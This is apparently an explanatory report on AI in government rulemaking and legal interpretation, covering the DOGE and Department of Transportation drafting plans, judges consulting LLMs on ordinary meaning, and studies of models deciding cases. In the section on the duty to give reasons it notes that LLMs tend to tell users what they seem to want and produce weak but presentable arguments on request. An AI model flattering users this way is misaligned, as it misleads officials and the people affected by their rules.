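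The grounds for deletion also went well beyond what statutes require. DOGE had given the model nine criteria, including whether a regulation imposed costs that "appear to outweigh public benefits" and whether it held back innovation. DOGE attributed the list to an executive order and to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. That decision is about who interprets statutes, and gives no grounds for deleting a rule because it costs too much. Whether a housing rule is worth its cost is a matter of political judgment, but SweetREX would have given HUD's staff the answer as part of a legal analysis.

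Outsiders cannot easily check how the model weighed these criteria. DOGE's prompts contained more than 8,000 words of instructions, and HUD withheld over 100 documents about the exercise. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD relied on an exemption that protects candid policy discussions among staff.

It is unclear whether SweetREX ever removed a rule. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the released documents, who said that neither they nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal, would show whether it had. HUD's public list of its AI systems does not include the tool. A second person, formerly at the Department of Labor, called DOGE's assumptions about the time staff spend on public comments "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even for rules the department was rushing. The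 idea has nevertheless spread. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that both identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

### "Good enough"

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords and got back what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a rule it intends to make. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The presenter was not much worried about hallucinations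 because he expected staff to catch them, and he reportedly dismissed most of the explanatory part of such documents as "word salad".

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a later meeting that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. The department's rules govern the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, and Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to leaving rulemaking to a high school intern. Zerzan also described the department as leading a wider federal effort. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one of them called the claim marketing.

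One employee said the department had by then used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. It does not seem to be publicly known whether Gemini has drafted any rule now in force. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from an August Bloomberg report, describes a more modest use in the department's published plans, in which AI agents sort public comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

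### The duty to give reasons

When someone challenges a regulation, judges examine the explanatory part that the presenter dismissed. Congress can pass a law without giving reasons. Agencies are run by unelected officials and can make binding rules only under powers delegated by Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually publish its proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and justify the final rule. A court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

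The Supreme Court explained what those words mean in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case that the Department of Transportation lost. In 1981 the department's road safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers were planning to fit automatic belts that people could detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. Under the Court's test, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one too implausible to be the product of expertise. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) applies this test to the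 Gemini plan.

A good model might be able to write a justification that meets this test. If a model had been given the agency's file in 1981, its draft might well have included airbags. A judge can compare the published reasons with the evidence without knowing who wrote them, and junior staff have always drafted such texts for officials to sign.

That depends partly on how an official phrases the question. LLMs tend to give users what they seem to want, and Ascher warns that they will produce weak but presentable arguments on request. If an official asks Gemini for grounds to repeal the seat belt rule, it may supply several and leave out the alternative that defeats the case for repeal. *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, from the pro-deregulation Americans for Prosperity Foundation, recommends using AI to find duplicate regulations and those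 that stray from their statutes, with agency staff following up on its suggestions. But it concedes that a court could strike down a rule over an error, even a minor one that is easy to correct.

Ascher argues that even when AI generates good reasons for a rule, the rule may be unlawful if officials merely proofread it, because the law requires them to consider the relevant factors, respond to comments and keep an open mind on important points. He calls this argument reasonable but untested. Courts have similarly insisted, in cases about older computer models, that responsibility for a policy lies "with the agency rather than the computer". But American judges are reluctant to look beyond an agency's published reasons and ask what officials were really thinking.

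Courts occasionally reject the reason an agency gives for a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The government had said it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that this reason was contrived. A repeal is open to the same objection if an official settles on it first and then has Gemini produce grounds for it. But a challenger would need proof, such as the prompts or an email showing what the official was after, and agencies may try to withhold these, as HUD did.

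Critics also object that nobody can generally say how an AI system reached its conclusions. One contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that agencies and courts need at least to know how a model was trained, to assess whether improper factors influenced it. The problem seems less serious when a model writes out an argument that an official can check than when it only attaches a label. SEJ reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. But an agency can't simply treat comments as votes. If 50,000 form letters support a new brake standard and one engineer points out that the brakes will fail in freezing weather, the agency has to answer the engineer, whose objection would count as only one opposing comment in a tally of sentiment.

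In his essay for the Harvard journal, Ascher compares an LLM to a capable junior employee whose work a manager must review. On this view, agencies should not use one where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A government lawyer can read one judgment and confirm that a rule is consistent with it, but to confirm a model's claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent, she would have to redo the research.

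Comment summaries are a borderline case. Ascher suggests testing the tools on old rulemakings, where the agency can compare a model's summary with its own analysis. He also wants reviewers to see the prompts, because it is hard to tell from a fluent answer that the question was leading. He is extremely sceptical of plans like DOGE's and the Department of Transportation's to automate most of the work. He admits that his view of the technology is a layman's and could go out of date. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be no easier to find.

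### What legislatures could gain

Elected lawmakers don't have to give courts this kind of justification, so the case for AI drafting is stronger in legislatures. Schneier and Sanders point out that people make drafting errors too. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010, runs to about 900 pages. A few of its words, read literally, denied subsidies to people in most states, and the reform might have collapsed if the Supreme Court had not read them in context in 2015. A model that searched a bill for contradictions before the vote could plausibly catch such an error. Lawmakers have also long relied on lobbyists for drafts, and a councillor with no staff might need lobbyists less if she had a model. Schneier and Sanders are most hopeful about tools that help governments hear from the public, which civic groups have tried in Taiwan, Scotland and elsewhere.

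They do not expect AI to make lawmaking much faster. Drafting a law usually takes less time than amending it, trading concessions and reaching agreement, even within a small monarchic elite. If they are right, the UAE can achieve its 70% speedup only by cutting the time people spend disagreeing, which would be a bad way to save time.

The larger change they foresee is that laws will become more detailed. A drafter could use a model to replace a general standard with provisions for thousands of special cases, so that legislators rather than judges would decide them. But whoever directs the model could impose a preference on every special case and hide some of those preferences. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for loopholes that may go unnoticed until they take effect.

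The park by-law could contain an exception written to favour one company: "This ban does not apply to a shared electric vehicle under 20 kilograms whose operator held a council licence on 1 March." If only one company held a licence on that date, the clause exempts only that company, though it looks like a sensible condition about weight and licensing. Lobbyists have long written such exceptions by hand. With an LLM, one lobbyist could write a hundred in an afternoon, each fitted to a different part of a long bill. Opponents could also ask an LLM who benefits from each clause, if they get the bill early enough to check the answers before the vote.

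The Department of Transportation's plan would also use up reviewers' reading time faster than anything else. At 20 minutes a draft, one employee could produce 24 draft rules in an eight-hour day. Final rules with their justifications often run to hundreds of pages. If each draft had 300 pages and a reviewer spent two minutes on each page, checking that day's output would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher therefore argues that an agency should let a model write only as much as its staff can properly review. Otherwise its lawyers would be in the same position as the judge with thirty more files. They would still sign every rule, but the model would have chosen between "may" and "must" in most of them.

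## Using language models to interpret statutes and contracts

A judge might have to interpret a choice between "may" and "must" years after the vote, when nobody remembers who made it. Many American judges look for a text's ordinary meaning, which is what its words would convey to a competent speaker in context. On this approach, Ms Reed's case depends on whether readers would take "No vehicles in the park" to cover an electric scooter.

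Put that way, it is a question of fact about how people use English, and a judge is only one speaker, probably older and better educated than most. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, recalls Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting during a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful method. Courts rarely do this, partly because of the expense. Arbel cites an estimate that a survey costs the federal government $65,000. An LLM is trained on the writing of a vast number of people and answers for a few cents, so a judge might understandably treat it as a cheap poll.

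Judges already have two other tools, dictionaries and corpora. A dictionary gives a definition that an editor wrote for general use, and both sides can look up the same text. But it mostly defines words one at a time and seldom shows whether a word covers a borderline case. A corpus is a searchable collection of real texts, such as newspapers and novels. Ms Reed's lawyer could find every sentence in which "vehicle" appears near "scooter", count how often the writer treats a scooter as a kind of vehicle, and give the list to the council's solicitor, who might count differently.

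An LLM can answer the exact question in seconds, even about a phrase that no dictionary defines. But it does not show the sentences its answer is based on, because training has turned them into billions of numbers. If a judge asks for reasons, the model generates more text. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who defend corpus methods, have called this a kind of artificial intuition. The older tools have weaknesses too. *Generative Gap Filling*, an August 2026 paper by Arbel and Hoffman, cites experiments by Kevin Tobia in which dictionaries, corpus searches and lay people's judgements pointed to different meanings.

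### A trampoline and a robbery

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, brought LLMs into this debate. His court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* in May 2024 (Eleventh Circuit, 2024). James Snell, a contractor, had sunk a trampoline into the ground, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden edge. After a lawsuit alleged that a child had been injured on the edge, his insurer refused to cover him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the term.

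Newsom spent hours on the word "landscaping." One dictionary definition referred to altering the plant cover, which would leave out garden paths. Others required an aesthetic purpose, which would leave out regrading a yard to keep water away from the house. Newsom had once done that himself and was sure it was landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why and did not want to decide on instinct.

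Half as a joke, Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer defined it as altering the visible features of a piece of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with paths, fences and water features as examples. Newsom worried about accepting this definition because it matched his own sense of the word, so he also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, a step he admitted might have been a mistake. ChatGPT's reply was yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Snell needed a stronger claim, because a speaker can consider something part of landscaping even if most speakers never call it that.

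None of this affected the result. The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application formed part of the policy. Newsom joined the ruling and wrote separately to propose that judges who care about ordinary meaning should consider whether LLMs might help. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) quotes him describing himself as "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

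Judge Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery without touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a heavier sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody, and earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions had stretched this to cover threats with a gun. Newsom had to follow those decisions but thought them wrong. As far as he knew, no reputable dictionary defined the whole phrase. His colleague Robin Rosenbaum looked up each word and combined the definitions. This worked here, but Newsom pointed out that it would fail for a phrase like "white noise". When he asked ChatGPT, it defined physical restraint as limiting someone's movement by force or with a device such as handcuffs, and Claude's answer was much the same.

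When Newsom asked the models the same question again, the wording of their answers changed. Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes the "mini experiment" that followed, in which he repeated the question several times to see whether the differences mattered. The differences worried him at first, but he came to think them natural, because people also vary in how they explain a phrase. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes his view that LLMs are imperfect but that "it would be myopic to ignore them".

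In both cases, the models' answers favoured the party who lost. Snell needed a broad reading of "landscaping", and Deleon needed a narrow reading of "physically restrained". Snell lost because of a form he had filled in and Deleon lost because of precedent, so neither outcome depended much on how people ordinarily use those words.

The analogy with human variation is also flawed, because a poll of 100 people collects 100 views, while 100 answers from one model all come from a single set of probabilities. The answers vary because the software picks each next word partly at random. If all 100 of the model's answers agree, the judge has learned that the model is consistent, but not that English speakers agree.

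### When the wording of the question decides the answer

Newsom drew on "Generative Interpretation", a 2024 article in which Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that LLMs could help courts read contracts. One reason they gave was that a model processes each word together with the words around it, so it can distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. They also acknowledged that most contract cases have no "ground truth", a known right answer against which to check the model.

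James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein made this the central point of their reply, "Generative Misinterpretation" (2026). A bank can check a fraud detector against transactions that turned out to be fraudulent. If a model classifies Ms Reed's scooter as a vehicle, there is nothing comparable to check the answer against, because the meaning of the by-law is what is in dispute. Grimmelmann and his colleagues therefore argue that no experiment can show that the method gives correct results.

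Other critics object that a model's answer depends too much on how the question is phrased. Suppose the council's solicitor asks a model whether the council should win the scooter case, and it answers yes. Ms Reed's lawyer gives the same model the same facts and asks whether Ms Reed should win, and it answers yes again. Both sides could then cite the model in their briefs. Arbel and Hoffman tested for this problem in disputes based on 145 commercial contracts and found that the models' answers to the two versions of the question were consistent about 85% of the time.

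A small change in a model's probabilities can reverse its answer. Suppose one wording of a question gives "yes" a probability of 53% and another gives it 47%. A judge who sees only the likelier answer gets "yes" from the first wording and "no" from the second.

Jonathan Choi, who called off-the-shelf LLMs "unreliable judges" in the title of his paper, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 2,000 rewordings of five contested questions from appeal cases. He reported how widely the answers spread. Arbel and Hoffman, whose method he was criticising, used his figures to estimate how often rewording reversed the verdict. In two cases it did so no more than 3% of the time, and in a third between 2% and 9%. In the other two, the ranges were 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%, which is close to chance. The estimates also depend on how one measures the model's answer. For one question, the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave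 to the first word of its reply imply a reversal rate of at least 28%, while a separate confidence score implies at most 3.5%.

Two other teams reached similar conclusions. Brandon Waldon and colleagues found that a model's judgements about language are "highly sensitive to subtle prompting variations", and that a user can easily steer them towards what she already believes. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues argue that training on huge amounts of text does not by itself prepare a model for questions of ordinary meaning, because its answers vary with the prompt. A judge who tries three wordings and reports the one she likes may honestly believe it was the clearest.

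Arbel and Hoffman reply that people are no more consistent than models. Choi also asked people and models to rate questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's rating was 21 to 23 points away from the group's average. The three models Choi tested missed that average by 20 to 24 points, so a model predicts it about as well as one person does. But the models were a poor substitute for the poll of 100 people that Roberts wanted, because averaging that many answers would cut the typical error by a factor of about ten, to two or three points.

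The instability could still be useful. If a judge has software reword the question a few hundred times and the answer never changes, the language probably supports one reading. If the answer keeps changing, the case is likely to be in Hart's penumbra, and somebody has to decide it. A single query can't distinguish these two kinds of case. Arbel and Hoffman similarly say that courts can measure a model's uncertainty.

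### What agreement with lay people proves

Many legal standards depend on what is reasonable, and here too ordinary people's views are at least relevant. In a study published in September 2026, Patel and colleagues at Duke University compared 26 LLMs with 500 people on 25 such questions. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. For each question, half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times and told it to reply with a number and no reasoning.

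They conclude that the models generally track human judgement, but on 23 of the 25 questions the models' answers followed a significantly different distribution from those of the people asked for a reasonable amount. On 20, the spread differed, usually because the models' answers clustered tightly around one number. Nearly all their answers to the landlord question were 24 hours, and at least half their answers on what a city may charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park were exactly $50. The law deliberately left both matters to judgement, but the models answered as if a rule already existed. These results do not fit well with Newsom's idea that variation in a model's answers mirrors variation among speakers.

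Some of the typical answers were also far apart:

| Reasonable amount | Median, people | Median, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

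Patel and colleagues write that the typical answers did not diverge wildly on any question, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 10 days and 90. They do report that the models tended to favour the government and companies. The models' answers were also slightly closer to men's than to women's, and slightly closer to those of white, older and more educated people than to other people's. For example, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people who had less education. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models, which may reason before answering, could behave differently.

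The 90-day answer may also have come from statute. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and provides for detention during that period. California's civil code presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to their questions were in the models' training data, but it seems quite likely that these two were. The prompt asked for "legally reasonable" amounts, so a model that repeated a statutory figure may have been closer to the law than the people were. Repeating the figure would be a failure only if the aim was to find out what people think.

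Arbel tested whether models' judgments depend on the same facts as people's. He gave different versions of the same story to thousands of separate chat sessions, none of which had access to the others. In a story about an accident, some versions said that a certain precaution was common and others that it was rare. Both people and models gave more weight to whether others take the precaution than to whether it was worth its cost, which is what should matter according to textbook economics. Across three experiments, on negligence, contracts and sexual consent, the better models generally responded to the same features of a story as people did, though often with different weights. In the consent study, they also reproduced a pattern that Arbel calls paradoxical, in which people see more consent after some kinds of deception than after others.

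Results like these suggest that certain models can predict roughly how ordinary people will react to a story, which could help a lawyer preparing for a jury or a legislator testing whether the public will understand a notice. They do not show that a model has found the right legal answer, since a model that copies lay people will also copy their mistakes. The law also often has reasons to depart from lay opinion. As Patel and colleagues note, a ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade does not refer to what the public thinks of cartels.

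Even when ordinary meaning is the accepted test, a court still has to decide whose ordinary meaning counts. Readers in 1950 and readers today may understand a word differently, and so may butchers and their customers. In a New York case, a Swiss buyer and an American seller disagreed about whether "chicken" in their contract meant only young birds for roasting or also older ones for stewing. The judge could not have learned what those two companies meant from even a perfect survey of the public. If 55% of people called Ms Reed's scooter a vehicle, that would not settle her case either, because somebody would still have to explain why the other 45% should have known to leave their scooters at the gate.

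### Five advisers, one contract

A judge who wants to consult AI also has to choose a system. John Rizner and Matthew Krzus tested five leading systems on a classic problem of contract law. The problem is whether a supplier that has promised goods to one customer should break the contract, and compensate that customer in full, when another offers a much better price. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a contract obliges the supplier only to perform or pay damages, so there is nothing wrong with paying. Others think the supplier should keep its promise.

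Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises 158,388 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.3% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. Their recommendations differed even though every model correctly calculated that breach would become profitable at about $2,001.

Small changes to the setup affected the models differently, sometimes in opposite directions. A clause fixing compensation in advance made the models more likely to favor breach, by 8.9 percentage points on average. Such clauses also make people more willing to breach. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of favoring breach by 24.4 points for Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and left it at 100% for GPT-5. If those shifts apply to the figures above, one of the first two models would advise a client who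 asked for a lawyer's view to breach about 28% of the time, and the other would do so about 50% of the time.

Rizner works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software, and all three models now have successors. The decisions are also variations on one problem put to five systems, so their number is less impressive than it sounds. But the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is too wide to treat the choice of software as a technical detail. The models were giving advice, and they might differ less on what a clause means. Still, a small business that asks a chatbot whether it must honour a deal is likely to take an answer that reflects how the model treats promises as a statement of the business's legal position.

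### Filling the gaps in a contract

Contracts also leave things out. A supply agreement may set prices and quantities but not specify who pays for bottles made based on a forecast. Courts then supply the missing term, and scholars have long suspected that judges draw on their own preferences when they do. To test whether the rest of the contract contains the answer, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause and asked readers to predict what it provided. The test was also meant to answer the objection that nobody can grade a model's interpretations.

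Researchers tested lay people, legal professionals and LLMs on three contracts, each with a hidden clause. One contract was between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G. In the scenario, the artist slips, gets hurt and has to cancel a show, and the agency wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Readers chose between four answers, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. On average, 465 lay people were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six LLMs averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

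Part of this lead is probably due to the lay readers' impatience. Another section of the Polo G contract stated outright that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, yet only 32% of them chose the right answer. They were doing an online survey for about $12 an hour, and many must have skimmed. A lawyer with a client's money at stake would read more carefully.

The models could also answer many of the questions from prior knowledge. When the researchers withheld the contract and gave only its title and the dispute, accuracy fell no lower than 68%. It fell to 60% when they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, and they describe the models as "excessively obstinate". The pattern was similar with 119 recent commercial contracts. The models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time overall, about 94% of the time when it followed the usual practice, and about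 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

Arbel and Hoffman say the models' 60% on unusual contracts still beats every human group. But they give no human scores for those contracts, so they are comparing models on hard material with people on easier material. In a separate test with yes-or-no answers, they selected disputes that models tended to get wrong without the contract. Reading the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, about the same as random guessing. When they asked what price a bottle maker could charge for unwanted stock, all 84 runs that had got the main question right got this one wrong. In 81 of them, the model chose the same wrong answer, apparently because a price list appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

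The experiment answers part of Grimmelmann's objection. There is a right answer to what a hidden clause said, and the models found it more often than people did. But the parties had agreed on these terms and written them down. When a contract is silent because the parties could not agree, there is no term to recover, as Arbel and Hoffman accept. They leave open whether the method could extend to statutes, where the difficulty seems even greater, since a legislature may have passed a vague phrase because its members wanted different things.

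They want judges to still make the decision. Each side would submit a model's prediction as evidence, with the model's name and version, the exact prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh both and give reasons. A judge who wanted to query a model about a gap would have to tell the parties in advance. These rules would at least expose the problem with the three wordings, because an opponent could try a fourth wording.

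Companies could also agree on a model when they sign a contract. Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, which would name the LLM that a court should consult first about an omitted or ambiguous term, and the procedure for consulting it. Rizner likewise suggests agreeing on a "model of record". Contracts already refer to outside texts, and some name a dictionary. Both sides could then run the model on the draft to see how it would fill each gap. They could leave the gap if they liked the prediction, or write a term if they didn't. But a party that disliked the prediction might keep quiet to save the deal, and a court would later have to decide whether its silence meant consent.

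Naming several models would help less than expected, because the six that Arbel and Hoffman tested tended to make the same mistakes. All six were wrong on five of the 119 contracts. The parties would also need equal bargaining power to have a real choice of model. In a consumer contract, the company would presumably choose, after checking which model interpreted the terms most in its favour.

When a contract clause names a language model to interpret the contract, the version number may be the hardest part to draft. Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause names a model "or any successor", and they think a clause with no version should cover later releases, as references to industry standards often do. But when a standards body revises a standard, it publishes the new text, and the parties can read what has changed. A new version of a model comes with no list of the contract terms whose interpretation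 has changed. The parties would have to run their contract through it again to find out, and by then one of them might prefer the new answer. If they specify a fixed version instead, they depend on the developer to keep an old model running for as long as the contract lasts.

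## What happens when language models decide cases

A judge who has worked out what a by-law or contract means still has to decide who wins. She may have to choose between precedents, weigh two good arguments, or apply a rule she thinks will produce an unfair result. Researchers have tested LLMs on these tasks by giving them written cases to decide. In the most informative experiments, real judges had already decided the same cases. Much of this work is about formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule alone, without weighing sympathy or consequences.

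### Sympathy and precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model read the facts, the relevant law and a summary of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the case for earlier experiments with 31 US federal judges and with law students. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent or gone against it. Legally, only the difference in precedent should affect the decision.

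GPT-4o's rulings, like the law students', depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The professional judges were swayed by how the defendant was portrayed, and precedent influenced them less. But the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, with only about eight in each, so two or three unusual judges could have changed the result.

Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Posner and Saran had Claude draft and then lightly edited, calls this tendency "deeply embedded in its architecture".

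One model and one case are not enough to support that conclusion, and later evidence points the other way. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments using short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, over about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced law and justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

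A tenant might lose her flat because she was in hospital and sent her renewal notice one day late. A person whose job is to apply the law may still look for a way to excuse her, and a person whose job is to be fair may still worry about a landlord who relied on the deadline. Based on Katz and Zamir's findings, an LLM would probably evict her if told to apply the law and let her stay if told to be fair. The formalism of these models therefore seems to depend heavily on one sentence in the prompt. Whoever writes that sentence for a court decides in advance, for every tenant, how strictly to apply the rule, which judges now decide case by case.

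Other changes to the prompt had less effect. Asking the models for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, though both affected people's decisions. Mentioning sympathy and asking for a prediction, which had both failed with GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, did reduce formalism here, but the models remained far more rigid than people. The weak effect of precedents is odd, because precedent had influenced GPT-4o in the appeal. Perhaps precedents affect a model's decisions mainly when they supply the rule, and add little when the case already states one.

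### One car accident, two states' laws

In *Silicon Formalism* (February 2026), Posner and Saran repeated their exercise with GPT-5, using a more ordinary dispute. The dispute came from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide an invented lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both people involved lived in the other state. The trial took place in a third state, Wyoming or South Dakota, so the judge first had to choose which state's law applied. The choice mattered because one state's law capped the damages.

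Suppose that a driver from Nebraska crashes in Kansas and injures his passenger, who is also from Nebraska, and that Kansas is the state with the cap. A Wyoming court applies the law of the place where the accident happened, a rule that lawyers call *lex loci delicti*. Kansas law therefore governs, and the passenger gets only the capped amount. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state that has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, but Klerman and Spamann assumed that it points to the state where both people live. Nebraska law governs, and the passenger gets full compensation. If the accident happens in Nebraska and both people live in Kansas, the answers swap:

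| Accident in | Both people live in | Trial in | Governing law | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Wyoming | Kansas | Capped |
| Kansas | Nebraska | South Dakota | Nebraska | Full |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Wyoming | Nebraska | Full |
| Nebraska | Kansas | South Dakota | Kansas | Capped |

Klerman and Spamann also made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, which gave eight versions in all.

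GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases, according to *AI jako soudce* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* gives GPT-5 a perfect score under both Wyoming's rule and South Dakota's standard. The judges did better under the rule, with Klerman and Spamann putting their compliance at about 77% in Wyoming and below 50% in South Dakota. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall 52%. If half the judges sat in each state, the South Dakota figure would have to be about 27%, and a gap that wide would be strange in a study that found "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The two papers may have counted compliance differently.

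The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary for a conflict-of-laws blog published by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to use the older place-of-accident rule instead. Judges in both states also leaned towards the injured passenger. In an earlier draft, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who always followed either habit would be right in exactly two rows of the table, so a score near 50% does not mean that the judges were guessing.

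GPT-5's perfect score under the standard is also hard to interpret. A judge could reasonably think that the place where a car crashed has a significant relationship to a lawsuit about the crash. By choosing the common home state every time, GPT-5 treated South Dakota's test as if it were a rule, much as the models that Patel and colleagues tested kept answering "24 hours" when asked how much notice a landlord should give. Posner and Saran accept that judges have some leeway under a standard, so apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a bad result. The original experiment had also been public for years before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the case and the expected answers may have been in the model's training data.

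Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but the other models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of cases, o4-mini in 79%, and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so in 50%, slightly below the human judges. The strongest recent models evidently follow the law strictly, but "formalist judge" does not describe AI in general, because models on sale only months earlier followed the law less often.

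### Asking the same question twenty times

In the researchers' view, the car accident case had a right answer, but many cases that reach appeal courts fall in Hart's penumbra and have none. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 such cases from American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They instructed OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names and making both sides equally strong.

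They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each question 20 times in identical words. They set the models' "temperature" to zero, which should make the software pick the most likely next token every time and so produce the same answer, but the answers often varied. If 14 of a model's answers favoured the first party and six the second, its stability on that question was 14/20, or 70%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. By that test, Claude was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%. They also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at a higher value, on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14, or 28%.

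The companies keep the workings of these models secret, so outsiders cannot be sure of the cause. One possibility is rounding. A model adds long lists of rounded numbers, and if busy servers add them in a different order, the total can change very slightly. That would be enough to change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One case about commercial speech depended on whether a restriction went further than the state's interest required, and all three models upheld the restriction in some runs and struck it down in others. An appeal court may find this harder to deal with than hallucination, because a lawyer can show that a citation is false but will struggle to show an error in a competent judgment,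 even if the model would have decided the other way on a different server.

The models' answers matched the real court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They matched one another much more often, in 70% to 79% of answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have been slanted towards one side in some cases, or that similar training may lead the models to similar answers.

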